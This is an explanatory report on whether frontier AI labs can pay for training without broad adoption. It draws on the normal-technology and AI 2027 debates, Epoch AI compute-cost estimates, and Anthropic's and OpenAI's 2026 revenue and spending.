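# Can frontier AI training be financed without revenue from broad adoption?

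## Why might slow adoption of AI cut off the money for training it?

To get a better artificial intelligence model, a company usually has to train a new one. Training means running an enormous amount of computation over text, code and other data, and adjusting the model until it performs well. The chips, buildings and electricity are expensive, and the company has to pay for them before it knows how much the finished model will earn. Only a few companies or divisions, called *frontier labs*, develop the most capable models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

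*Capability growth* is improvement in what the best AI models can do, whether or not anyone uses them. *Diffusion*, or adoption, is the spread of a technology into everyday use by people, firms and institutions. Some researchers expect AI to diffuse over decades, as electricity did. If customers come that slowly, the labs might run out of money for training, which would slow capability growth too.

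Whether slow adoption would cut off the money depends on who pays for training and what they want in return. Three terms from company accounts help describe their finances. *Capital expenditure*, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. *Free cash flow* is the cash from a company's operations minus its capex, so it is negative when capex is larger. *Cash burn* is how much more cash a company spends than it takes in over a period, and the company has to cover it from reserves or new funding. A company can report a profit and still have negative free cash flow, because accountants spread the cost of a data center over its years of use, while the company pays for it upfront.

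### The normal-technology view

The fullest case for slow diffusion is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan. They class AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform economies over decades.

The essay *AI as Normal Technology* divides AI's movement from research into the economy into stages. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. *Innovation* turns those methods into products. People and firms then decide whether to use the products, which is *adoption*, and full *diffusion* follows as workplaces, laws and habits change around them. Narayanan's slides of the same title give an example from software. The language model comes first, then an AI code editor, then individuals who use the editor to make simple apps, and finally extreme personalization,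 where software firms might write a separate program for every client.

Kapoor and Narayanan think most of the delay comes from people and organizations. Factory owners had access to electric power for nearly 40 years before it raised measured productivity, and the gains came only when they rebuilt their factories around the production line. The essay cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

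A second constraint limits how fast AI becomes useful at all. Self-driving cars improved through a loop in which better technology allowed more realistic driving, which supplied better data, which improved the technology. The loop took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan accepted that AI could learn to handle unusual cases without hand-written code, but thought that much of the learning would have to take place inside real organizations doing real tasks.

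Kapoor and Narayanan do not argue that slow diffusion would cut off funding for training. They call the speed of progress in methods "not directly relevant to the question of impacts" because they think both benefits and harms come from deployment. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they repeated that they expect slow impacts even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, and they thought it strange that a disappointing model release had persuaded people of their view.

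The essay does list some things that slow research into methods: researchers crowd around popular ideas, one design (the transformer) has dominated for most of a decade, and new approaches still face limits of computing and cost. It mentions the cost limit in one sentence. Later, when arguing that governments could not keep advanced AI in a few hands, it describes even the high cost of training a leading model as "insignificant" for well-funded organizations and nation states. That nearly contradicts the argument that slow adoption would cut off the money for training.

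Kapoor and Narayanan came closest to arguing that slow adoption could cut off funding for AI training in their August 2024 post, *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*. AI companies were then planning to spend a trillion dollars on hardware and data centers, with little to show for it. The post names five obstacles to making consumer products that would justify the investment: cost, reliability, privacy, safety and security, and the user interface. Even after developers overcome these, Kapoor and Narayanan expected organizations to need a decade or more to work AI into what they do. A reader could conclude from the planned spending and the slow adoption that funding is at risk, but Kapoor and Narayanan declined to make any prediction about a bubble.

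### A forecast in which the labs come first

The best-known opposing forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published in the same month as the Princeton essay. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo summarized it in Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (2025), a recorded debate with Narayanan. In the scenario, AI takes over programming. Research then speeds up and produces AI that can carry out the whole research process, which speeds research up again, until AI systems surpass people at every relevant cognitive task. Kokotajlo said the scenario's economy looks basically the same in 2027 as in 2025 because the rapid advance happens inside the AI companies, and everything else starts to transform in 2028.

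AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan. It expects a loop of self-improvement to begin within 2 to 10 years. Its main argument about diffusion is that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, so the most cautious ones hardly matter. The adopters it considers most important are the labs themselves, the government and the military. Labs face little regulation and are good at using AI, so little stops them from using each new model for research straight away, even if a hospital takes fifteen years to approve a diagnostic tool.

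In a conversation with Narayanan, Cotra worried about the same possibility, that AI's effects might arrive late and suddenly because companies had applied it almost entirely to further AI research. Narayanan answered that the effect on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside the companies. Cotra could be right about what happens inside the companies and Narayanan about the effect outside them.

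The point about key adopters is a strong reply about impact, but it doesn't fully explain where the money would come from. A lab that uses its own model to speed up its research saves time and perhaps wages, but brings in no outside cash. Governments do provide some, and the AI Futures Project mentions $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed in 2025 with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. That sum is small compared with the spending in the group's own scenario. If anything, the forecast makes the funding question more pressing, since somebody has to pay for the fastest period of AI development while most of the economy carries on as before.

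### The funding argument, step by step

*Finance and AI Timelines*, a forum post written in response to AI 2027, states the argument more openly than better-known sources do. It says investors were willing to let AI companies burn money, but would demand profits once the sums became large and a recession or falling stock market arrived. The labs would then move talent and resources away from the race to very advanced AI and toward products that customers will buy, such as a replacement for web search, perhaps with advertisements, or customer-service agents for large firms. This would slow progress. The products might eventually earn enough to pay for the data centers, but the post predicts that growth funded by earnings would be much slower than growth funded by venture capital.

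Laid out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Capability growth needs more computing power.
2. More computing power needs more spending.
3. That spending can continue only if revenue arrives soon enough.
4. Enough revenue needs broad adoption.
5. Broad adoption is slow.

If all five hold, the money runs short and capability growth slows. Each of them has opponents.

Some people think better software alone could keep making AI more capable, without more computing power. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether AI that automates AI research could set off self-reinforcing progress on a fixed amount of hardware. If so, a lab that could no longer afford more chips might still advance quickly, provided AI was already doing its research and it could pay to run the chips it had. The AI Futures Project's estimate gives computing power a larger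 role. Kokotajlo explained on the Bankless recording that the group asked researchers at AI companies how much slower their work would go with less compute. It then treated AI researchers running at about 30 times human speed as a company that moves 30 times faster on one thirtieth of the compute, and applied the slowdown from the poll. Together with a second method, this gave research at roughly 25 times the normal speed. Because the slowdown is part of the calculation, a shortage of compute could still hold back research even under this very fast forecast.

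Spending need not rise in step with computing power if computing gets cheaper. In their 2024 post, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that the cost of a given level of capability had fallen more than 100-fold in 18 months. An older OpenAI model had cost $20 per million tokens (the fragments of text by which labs charge), and a more powerful one cost 15 cents. But this is the price of using a model of fixed quality. Falling costs help a lab catch up with last year's best model, but a lab trying to surpass this year's best can put the savings into a larger training run, and its competitors will probably do so.

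A commentator quoted in *Is the AI industry in a bubble?* guessed that investor enthusiasm might begin to fade if important uses did not become more apparent within 12 to 18 months. The same commentator thought a collapse might do less damage than the dot-com crash, since many of the companies now spending are better capitalized. Others doubt that investors can enforce a deadline. One reply to *Finance and AI Timelines* pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had prevailed over the company's board, and that investors showed little will to make him stop racing. It also noted that the main way for OpenAI to improve its profits would be to cut research spending. This supports the argument that slow adoption could cut off money for training, because it implies that research would be cut if investors did get their way.

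The fourth premise, that revenue needs broad adoption, is weaker than it looks, because revenue also depends on how much each customer pays, and a small group of heavy users can pay a lot. The AI Futures Project proposed willingness to pay as the simplest measure of how much AI matters to its users, and observed that this willingness was growing at a historically fast rate. By late 2026, AI revenue had grown very fast from a fairly narrow set of uses.

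*Finance and AI Timelines* expects commercial pressure to pull labs away from research, because a superhuman AI researcher earns nothing until its work reaches the final goal. That argument holds for customer service but not for programming, since software that writes code is both a product and a tool for building the next model. The company behind the coding product Cursor was already claiming a million daily users in 2025.

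The two camps mostly cite different measurements when they argue about whether adoption is slow. The AI Futures Project pointed to a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and a survey in which 62% of programmers used AI to help write code. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answered that such figures don't show what people do with the tool. In the American Medical Association's survey, a majority of doctors used AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They added that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

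Both sets of numbers can be accurate, but neither is enough to determine whether the labs can pay their bills. Suppose a technology starts with 0.1% of its eventual market and doubles its sales every year. After eight years it has about a quarter of that market. The remaining three quarters might take another thirty years, so diffusion would be slow overall, yet sellers would have had eight years of doubling revenue in which to raise and repay money. The funding argument holds only if adoption is slow early on and slow relative to the growth of training costs, which evidence that the whole process takes decades does not establish.

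### How much revenue comes before the leap?

According to *Finance and AI Timelines*, AI 2027 projects that the leading lab (which the post takes to be OpenAI) will be valued at $1 trillion within about a year of the scenario's publication, on annual revenue of $26 billion. Investment in data centers reaches half a trillion dollars a year, about 10% of all private investment in the United States. That investment is spread across many companies, so its ratio to one lab's revenue means little. The lab's valuation is more informative because, at about 38 times annual revenue, it makes sense only to investors who expect the future to be very different from the present.

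The scenario's answer to the funding argument is the assumption that investors will keep paying as long as the models keep improving. *Finance and AI Timelines* describes this as possible but unlikely.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has considered how much AI would earn before *takeoff*, the passage from ordinary economic growth to growth so fast that output doubles within a year. In a slow takeoff, which Christiano has defended, general AI systems earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before the explosive phase begins. A fast takeoff is compatible with almost any figure beforehand, and he put the range at $10 million to $10 trillion. Critics objected that believing in a fast takeoff doesn't commit anyone to a range.

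Christiano was trying to distinguish the two views by their predictions, and the link to funding is an inference from his argument. If takeoff is slow in his sense, AI will already be earning vast sums when the most expensive training happens, and labs can pay for that training from sales. Obstacles to adoption would then delay both the sales and the training, which roughly matches the funding argument. If takeoff is fast, a lab may have to make most of its progress with little to sell, so it depends on funders who will pay without seeing much revenue.

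Christiano suggested that cost might be a more reliable measure than revenue, because when a large technology company uses its own AI to write its own software, it makes no sale and the value never appears as AI revenue. This matters for funding because a company with a big business of its own can get a return on AI without selling it to outside customers.

### Three kinds of money

The people who pay for AI training want different things from it, and slow adoption threatens those goals to different degrees. Much of the disagreement about whether slow adoption would cut off funding comes from treating all investment as the same.

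| Kind of money | Who supplies it | What the supplier is waiting for | Effect on the funding argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money that needs AI adoption later | Venture funds, buyers of new shares, lenders, suppliers who give credit | Paying customers, in large numbers, eventually | Postpones the date by which revenue must arrive |
| Money earned from other businesses | Companies with profits from search, advertising, retail or software | Often a stronger main business; shareholders may still want AI to pay its way | Breaks the link between spending and AI revenue while the other profits last |
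| Money spent for non-commercial reasons | Governments, militaries, donors | Security, prestige, scientific or ideological aims | Removes the need for revenue while political or personal will lasts |

Lenders and shareholders belong in the same row, but only a loan has a repayment date. Shareholders can hold their shares for as long as they believe in the company's prospects, or sell to somebody who still does.

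Profits from other businesses were already paying for frontier AI work when AI 2027 appeared. A commenter on *Finance and AI Timelines* noted that Google had just caught up with the leaders with Gemini 2.5, which suggested that frontier AI didn't depend only on startups funded by venture capital. If a bear market cut off that capital, the commenter expected frontier AI to survive inside profitable technology giants or with state backing, with Microsoft and Amazon as possible "big brothers" for OpenAI and Anthropic. They also thought that fear of losing a race would lead the United States and China to use public money if private companies could no longer fund the work. On this view, a funding crisis would change who owns frontier AI and might slow its development for a while, but would not end it.

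Investors who are betting on superintelligence itself, and don't much care whether ordinary firms adopt today's products, fit the table poorly. Valuations from the spring of 2025 give a rough idea of how common that bet was. *Finance and AI Timelines* lists OpenAI at $260 billion, Anthropic at $61.5 billion and Safe Superintelligence, a startup that promised to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, at $32 billion. The post argues that the three had similar chances of building transformative AI but very different chances of becoming the next Alphabet or Meta, so the gaps between their valuations must reflect hopes for an ordinary, profitable business. The gaps could also reflect a belief that OpenAI had better research. Still, investors valued Safe Superintelligence at about an eighth as much as OpenAI, even though it had no product.

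## How much does frontier training cost, and how fast is the cost rising?

The funding argument holds only if the cost of research rises faster than labs can pay for it. Labs buy computing power, or *compute*, both to develop models (*R&D compute*) and to run finished ones, mostly to answer customers (*inference*). They also pay salaries and other costs.

R&D compute covers much more than the *final training run*, the single large run that produces a released model. Before that run, researchers test ideas in smaller runs, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026), who work with the research group Epoch AI, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with only about $500 million, or 9.6%, going into final runs. They also estimate that final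 runs made up 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies.

The price of a final run leaves out most of what a frontier lab must finance. It better indicates what an imitator might pay, since a company that already knows which ideas work can skip much of the search. For this reason, Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their money on final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation, and Anthropic had reported that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, which a company can use as training material. Z.ai's share looks more like OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether the expectation holds generally.

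### From arithmetic to dollars

Labs rarely publish the cost of a training run, so Denain and Wu calculated it from the amount of arithmetic involved. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Their formula is:

*cost = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour*

The part before the price gives the number of hours one chip would need. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu assumed an Nvidia H800 chip, which can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second at the precision most of the models used. *Utilization* is the fraction of that peak a real run achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. They assumed a utilization of 15% to 35% for the main stage of training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

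A training run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 11 million chip-hours at 25% utilization, which costs about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour. The same run costs $12 million with the best utilization and the lowest price, and $56 million with the worst utilization and the highest price. Plausible assumptions about utilization and price can therefore change the estimate almost fivefold, even when the number of operations is known exactly.

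The cost of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes, is harder to estimate. The model has to generate many attempts, which uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu put chip utilization at 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. They drew 50,000 random combinations of values for the uncertain inputs to see how widely the results varied.

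Total R&D compute spending was easier to find for the Chinese companies, since both disclosed it when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later. Much of the uncertainty about MiniMax comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which they estimated probably cost about $18 million to train, with a range of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share of MiniMax's R&D compute spending that went to final training runs falls to about 12%.

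These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because experiments leave chips idle more often while researchers fix failed jobs.

### Spending in 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI also broke down the whole budgets of three companies in 2025, including salaries and stock-based pay. R&D compute was the largest item in each.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
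|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, with other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Included above | 27% | 15% |

The Chinese figures come from the companies' listing documents. Anthropic's are rougher, because Epoch assembled them from reporting by the news outlet The Information. Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies expenses of $9.7 billion. The Information put its training spending at $4.1 billion and its gross margin at 40%. At that margin, providing the service cost 60% of revenue, so Epoch estimated inference at $2.7 billion. The remaining $2.9 billion covers staff and everything else. The expected loss was an optimistic projection from December 2025, but it was probably close to the result because the year was nearly over.

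OpenAI's bill was larger. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing as $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, summarizes press reports of OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which showed costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier.

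According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving a larger share to R&D in 2024. Half of that year's $16.3 billion is about $8 billion, so research compute would have grown by a factor of about 1.6, from $5 billion, while inference grew more than fourfold, from a little under $2 billion. Customers pay for much of the inference as they use it, but a lab has to pay for research before it has anything to sell. Growth in a lab's total compute bill can therefore greatly overstate the growth in what investors or other backers need to cover.

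### The bill in 2026

Both companies have since far exceeded those figures. OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You calculated that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts OpenAI's growth at about threefold a year.

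Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when it filed a prospectus to sell shares on the stock market. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, 3.8 times as much as in the same months of 2025 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Sacra, which analyzes private companies, reported $18.8 billion for the first nine months, 4.3 times as much as a year earlier.

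Some of that growth reflects higher prices. Anthropic said that compute under short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than compute it books for several years (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The $5 billion it spent on short-term compute was about half of its compute bill for the quarter. When a lab needs compute quickly, its costs can therefore rise faster than its computing power.

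These accounts of the prospectus give compute and infrastructure as one figure and do not separate research from inference. Sacra noted that the figure includes spending beyond serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to see how labs allocate their compute.

A chart accompanying *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026), in the trade magazine R&D World, puts Anthropic's R&D expense for the first half of 2026 at $9.74 billion. This figure can't fill the gap because it covers more than compute. Anthropic's entire compute bill for those months was $8.9 billion, so at least $0.8 billion of the R&D expense must have gone on other things, presumably including researchers' pay.

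The published totals limit how much Anthropic could have spent on research compute. It had revenue of $16.3 billion in the half-year and an operating loss of $0.7 billion, so its operating expenses were about $17.0 billion. R&D and compute add up to $18.7 billion, which exceeds that total, so at least $1.7 billion of research compute must be counted in both figures. If the chart uses the prospectus's definitions, Anthropic spent between $1.7 billion and $8.9 billion on research compute in those six months. The true figure is probably well inside that range, since Anthropic also had to serve customers and pay sales and office staff.

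### How much of the world's AI compute do the labs use?

A lab's costs also depend on how many chips are left to rent. Labs compete for chips with makers of video generators, companies that run freely available models, and social media companies, which use them to select advertisements and posts.

To compare fleets of different chips, Epoch AI converts them into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. It estimated OpenAI's fleet from the electric power its data centers drew, which OpenAI disclosed as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch assumed that each year's additions matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time, then divided the power by what each kind of chip draws in a server to get 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill and the price of a chip-hour gave a similar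 estimate of 1.64 million.

Anthropic at the end of 2024 is a simple example of the spending method. Epoch estimated that the company was then spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year and paying $1.95 an hour for one H100-equivalent. At that price, renting one chip for a full year (8,760 hours) costs about $17,000, so the money would have rented about 209,000 chips.

The two methods agree less closely for Anthropic in 2025. OpenAI estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three quarters of what OpenAI had, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill of $6.8 billion was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. OpenAI's estimate may also be biased, because it was describing a competitor to investors.

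Epoch AI gives these middle estimates for December 2025, with 90% ranges:

| Lab | H100-equivalents in use | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

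Together, the five labs had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. By then chipmakers had sold about 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but chips take time to install. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running and the five labs had 38% of them. If it takes two quarters, only about 12 million were running and the labs had around half. Epoch concluded in May 2026 that the five probably used less than half, which is still more likely.

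A lab with a small share of the world's chips can grow faster than the chip industry by outbidding other users. Epoch illustrated how long this could last with a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five.

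Later figures suggest that the world total is growing more slowly than that. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* put growth in total computing capacity at 2.6 times over a year. If the world total in Epoch's illustration grows 2.6 times a year instead of 3, the two labs reach 80% in a little over three years. If they quadruple their compute in 2026, as Epoch thought likely in May, and the other three labs keep their shares, the five would have close to half of the world's AI compute by the end of the year.

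The competition for chips was already visible in prices. In May 2026, Epoch reported that rental prices per chip-hour had risen by about 30% so far that year, and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the likeliest cause. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, more than twice its total compute spending in 2025, to rent a whole data center and part of another from SpaceX, the parent of a competing lab. The deal moved chips from one frontier lab to another, so it did not increase the five labs' combined share.

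Once the labs have taken most of the available chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world builds more. Epoch calculated that growing compute fourfold each year would then require total AI capital expenditure to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch considered this feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

### A $20 billion research bill after three years

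A leading lab could plausibly be spending $20 billion a year on research compute in late 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill came to almost $40 billion at an annual rate, so its research compute would cost about $20 billion a year if it devoted half of its compute to research, as OpenAI did in 2025. Half of OpenAI's planned spending for 2026 would be $25 billion.

| Yearly growth | After one year | After two years | After three years | Total over the three years |
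|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | $30 billion | $45 billion | $67.5 billion | $142.5 billion |
| 2 times | $40 billion | $80 billion | $160 billion | $280 billion |
| 4 times | $80 billion | $320 billion | $1,280 billion | $1,680 billion |

Growth of 1.5 times is close to the rise in OpenAI's research compute between 2024 and 2025. Growth of four times is the recent pace of Anthropic's total compute bill, including inference. Anthropic's research spending may have grown about as fast, since $20 billion would be nearly five times its 2025 training spending, but only the company knows.

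Extrapolating a few years of very fast growth soon gives absurd results. *Trends in economic inputs to AI* extrapolates Anthropic's staff growth and gets 9.4 million employees in 2033, more than the whole American technology industry employs. A commenter on the paper pointed out that OpenAI's own projections to 2030 had its R&D compute costs growing much more slowly than before.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026. If the company had to fund research entirely from these reserves, with sales covering only its other costs, they would barely last three years if research costs grew by a factor of 1.5 each year. They would run out about two months into the third year if costs doubled annually, and less than three months into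 the second if costs quadrupled.

Selling shares would pay for only a few more months of research. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in November, the company offered about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. That would cover four or five months of research at twofold growth, or a little over two months at fourfold growth.

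This test is too harsh for a company whose revenue has merely stopped growing. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion nearly covered its operating expenses of $17.5 billion, which included research and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. If revenue and all other costs stayed at that level, the reserves would need to pay only for research spending above $20 billion a year. If research spending grew by a factor of 1.5 each year, about $64 billion would be left after three years. If it doubled each year, the reserves would last until almost the middle of the third year, and if it quadrupled, until the fourth month of the second year.

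If revenue stalled, Anthropic could therefore sustain moderate growth in research for several years, but the fastest pace for little more than one. Even the moderate case depends on its other costs not rising, which is optimistic. Anthropic has signed commitments worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Rijo says they run over the next two decades, so they average about $45 billion a year, more than the company's compute bill in late 2026.

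Cheaper computing could partly offset a slowdown in spending. Epoch estimates that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Rental prices rose in 2026, but if they fell to match these gains, a research budget growing 1.5 times a year would buy almost twice as much compute each year as the year before, and more than seven times as much after three years.

If costs quadrupled every year, no company's reserves would last long. This one lab's research bill would reach $1.28 trillion in the third year, while Epoch AI expected AI capital expenditure by all companies to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Epoch's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) said the largest labs were planning infrastructure that cost far more than their profits and possibly more than they could raise by themselves. Even so, it concluded from Anthropic's case that financing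 was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

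## Does AI revenue depend on broad adoption?

The fourth premise of the funding argument is that labs can earn enough to pay for training only if adoption is broad. Anthropic is a good test because it sells mostly to businesses and had to publish its accounts before it sold shares in November 2026. The share price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

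Those accounts show revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that operations also brought in $3.9 billion of cash, after using $1.5 billion a year earlier. Anthropic rents most of its computing capacity and had capital expenditure of only $482 million, so *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts its free cash flow at about $3.45 billion. Customer payments therefore covered all of Anthropic's cash spending on research in that half-year, with some left over. Shareholders still bore part of the cost, because the company pays its staff partly in shares.

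Anthropic tracks its revenue per dollar spent on compute and infrastructure, including compute for research. Tully gives this ratio for two of the quarters below, and Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, gives it for the latest quarter. The other ratios are calculated from published totals.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the quarter before | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
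|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | – | $2.0 billion | $0.68 |
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | 48% | $3.0 billion | just under $0.70 |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and it went from an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before to a loss of $567 million. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that the second quarter was the only profitable one of the last seven. Even so, in less than a year the company's revenue rose from about 70 cents to well over a dollar for every dollar it spent on compute. Whether that required broad adoption depends on who the customers were.

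### A few thousand customers pay most of the bill

Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none accounted for more than 10%. In the third quarter alone, the top five's share was 21%. If the same five companies led throughout, their share must have been about 29% in the first half, so Anthropic was becoming less dependent on its largest customers.

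Revenue still depended heavily on a few big spenders. In the year to September 2026, about 11,900 customers paid at least $100,000 each. According to Sacra, they contributed $26.1 billion, or 74% of the year's revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the remaining $9 billion, or roughly $230 each.

The revenue is more concentrated than those averages suggest. Rijo reports that about 1,900 of the 11,900 customers paid more than $1 million, including about 250 that paid more than $10 million. The other 10,000 paid less than $1 million each, or less than $10 billion together. At least $16 billion, or 46% of Anthropic's total revenue that year, therefore came from about 1,900 customers.

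Most of the growth also seems to have come from customers Anthropic already had. The company reported *net revenue retention* of about 900%. This is normally what a group of customers pays now as a percentage of what the same group paid a year earlier, so existing customers were spending about nine times as much. Total revenue in the third quarter was a little over 12 times what it was a year earlier. If the retention figure covers all customers over the same period, about three quarters of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who were already paying in 2025.

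Customers can increase their spending this fast because most of them pay by use. Usage charges made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions 21%. An AI *agent*, which carries out a task in many steps, may call the model hundreds of times while it reads a body of code, edits it and runs tests. A company's bill can therefore multiply when it gives agents longer tasks, even if it adds no users.

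Coding is the most important of these uses, but its share of revenue is harder to establish. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, passed a *run rate* (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $2.5 billion in February 2026, according to an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Anthropic's total run rate that quarter was about $19 billion, so Claude Code supplied about 13% of it. The full share from coding must be larger, since many firms build Claude into their own coding products and pay for the model directly. Anthropic earns far less from each office worker who doesn't program. Companies with enterprise accounts pay an average of under $75 a month for each of these workers, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*.

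The number of customers understates how broad adoption is, because some of the 11,900 large customers each give many people access to Claude. The accounting firm Deloitte, for example, has made it available to more than 470,000 employees, and software companies offer it to users who may never deal with Anthropic. But judging by the $75 average, most of these people are probably light users.

### What OpenAI earns from a billion users

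OpenAI has the broadest adoption of any AI company, with 1.2 billion weekly users. Its revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Second-quarter revenue was 18% higher than first-quarter revenue. OpenAI told investors that it ended September with an annual run rate of about $50 billion. If sales stayed at that pace through December, 2026 revenue would be about $35 billion, compared with $13 billion in 2025.

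杨 (2026) reported in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*, on the Chinese technology site DoNews, that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was expected to grow by 50% to $10 billion. Business sales had doubled in a quarter, according to the article, and consumer sales had grown by 20%. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that consumers and businesses each supplied half of the revenue. These figures imply that businesses paid about $2.5 billion in the second quarter and consumers about $4.2 billion, so businesses accounted for about three quarters of the $3.3 billion increase.

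Consumers were paying OpenAI about $20 billion a year by then, or roughly $17 per weekly user. Just over 100 million of those users, fewer than one in ten, were subscribers. Anthropic's 11,900 largest customers had paid $26.1 billion over the previous twelve months. Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. This difference could explain some or all of the gap, but the comparison would still be between 11,900 customers and more than a billion people.

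### How far AI had spread by late 2026

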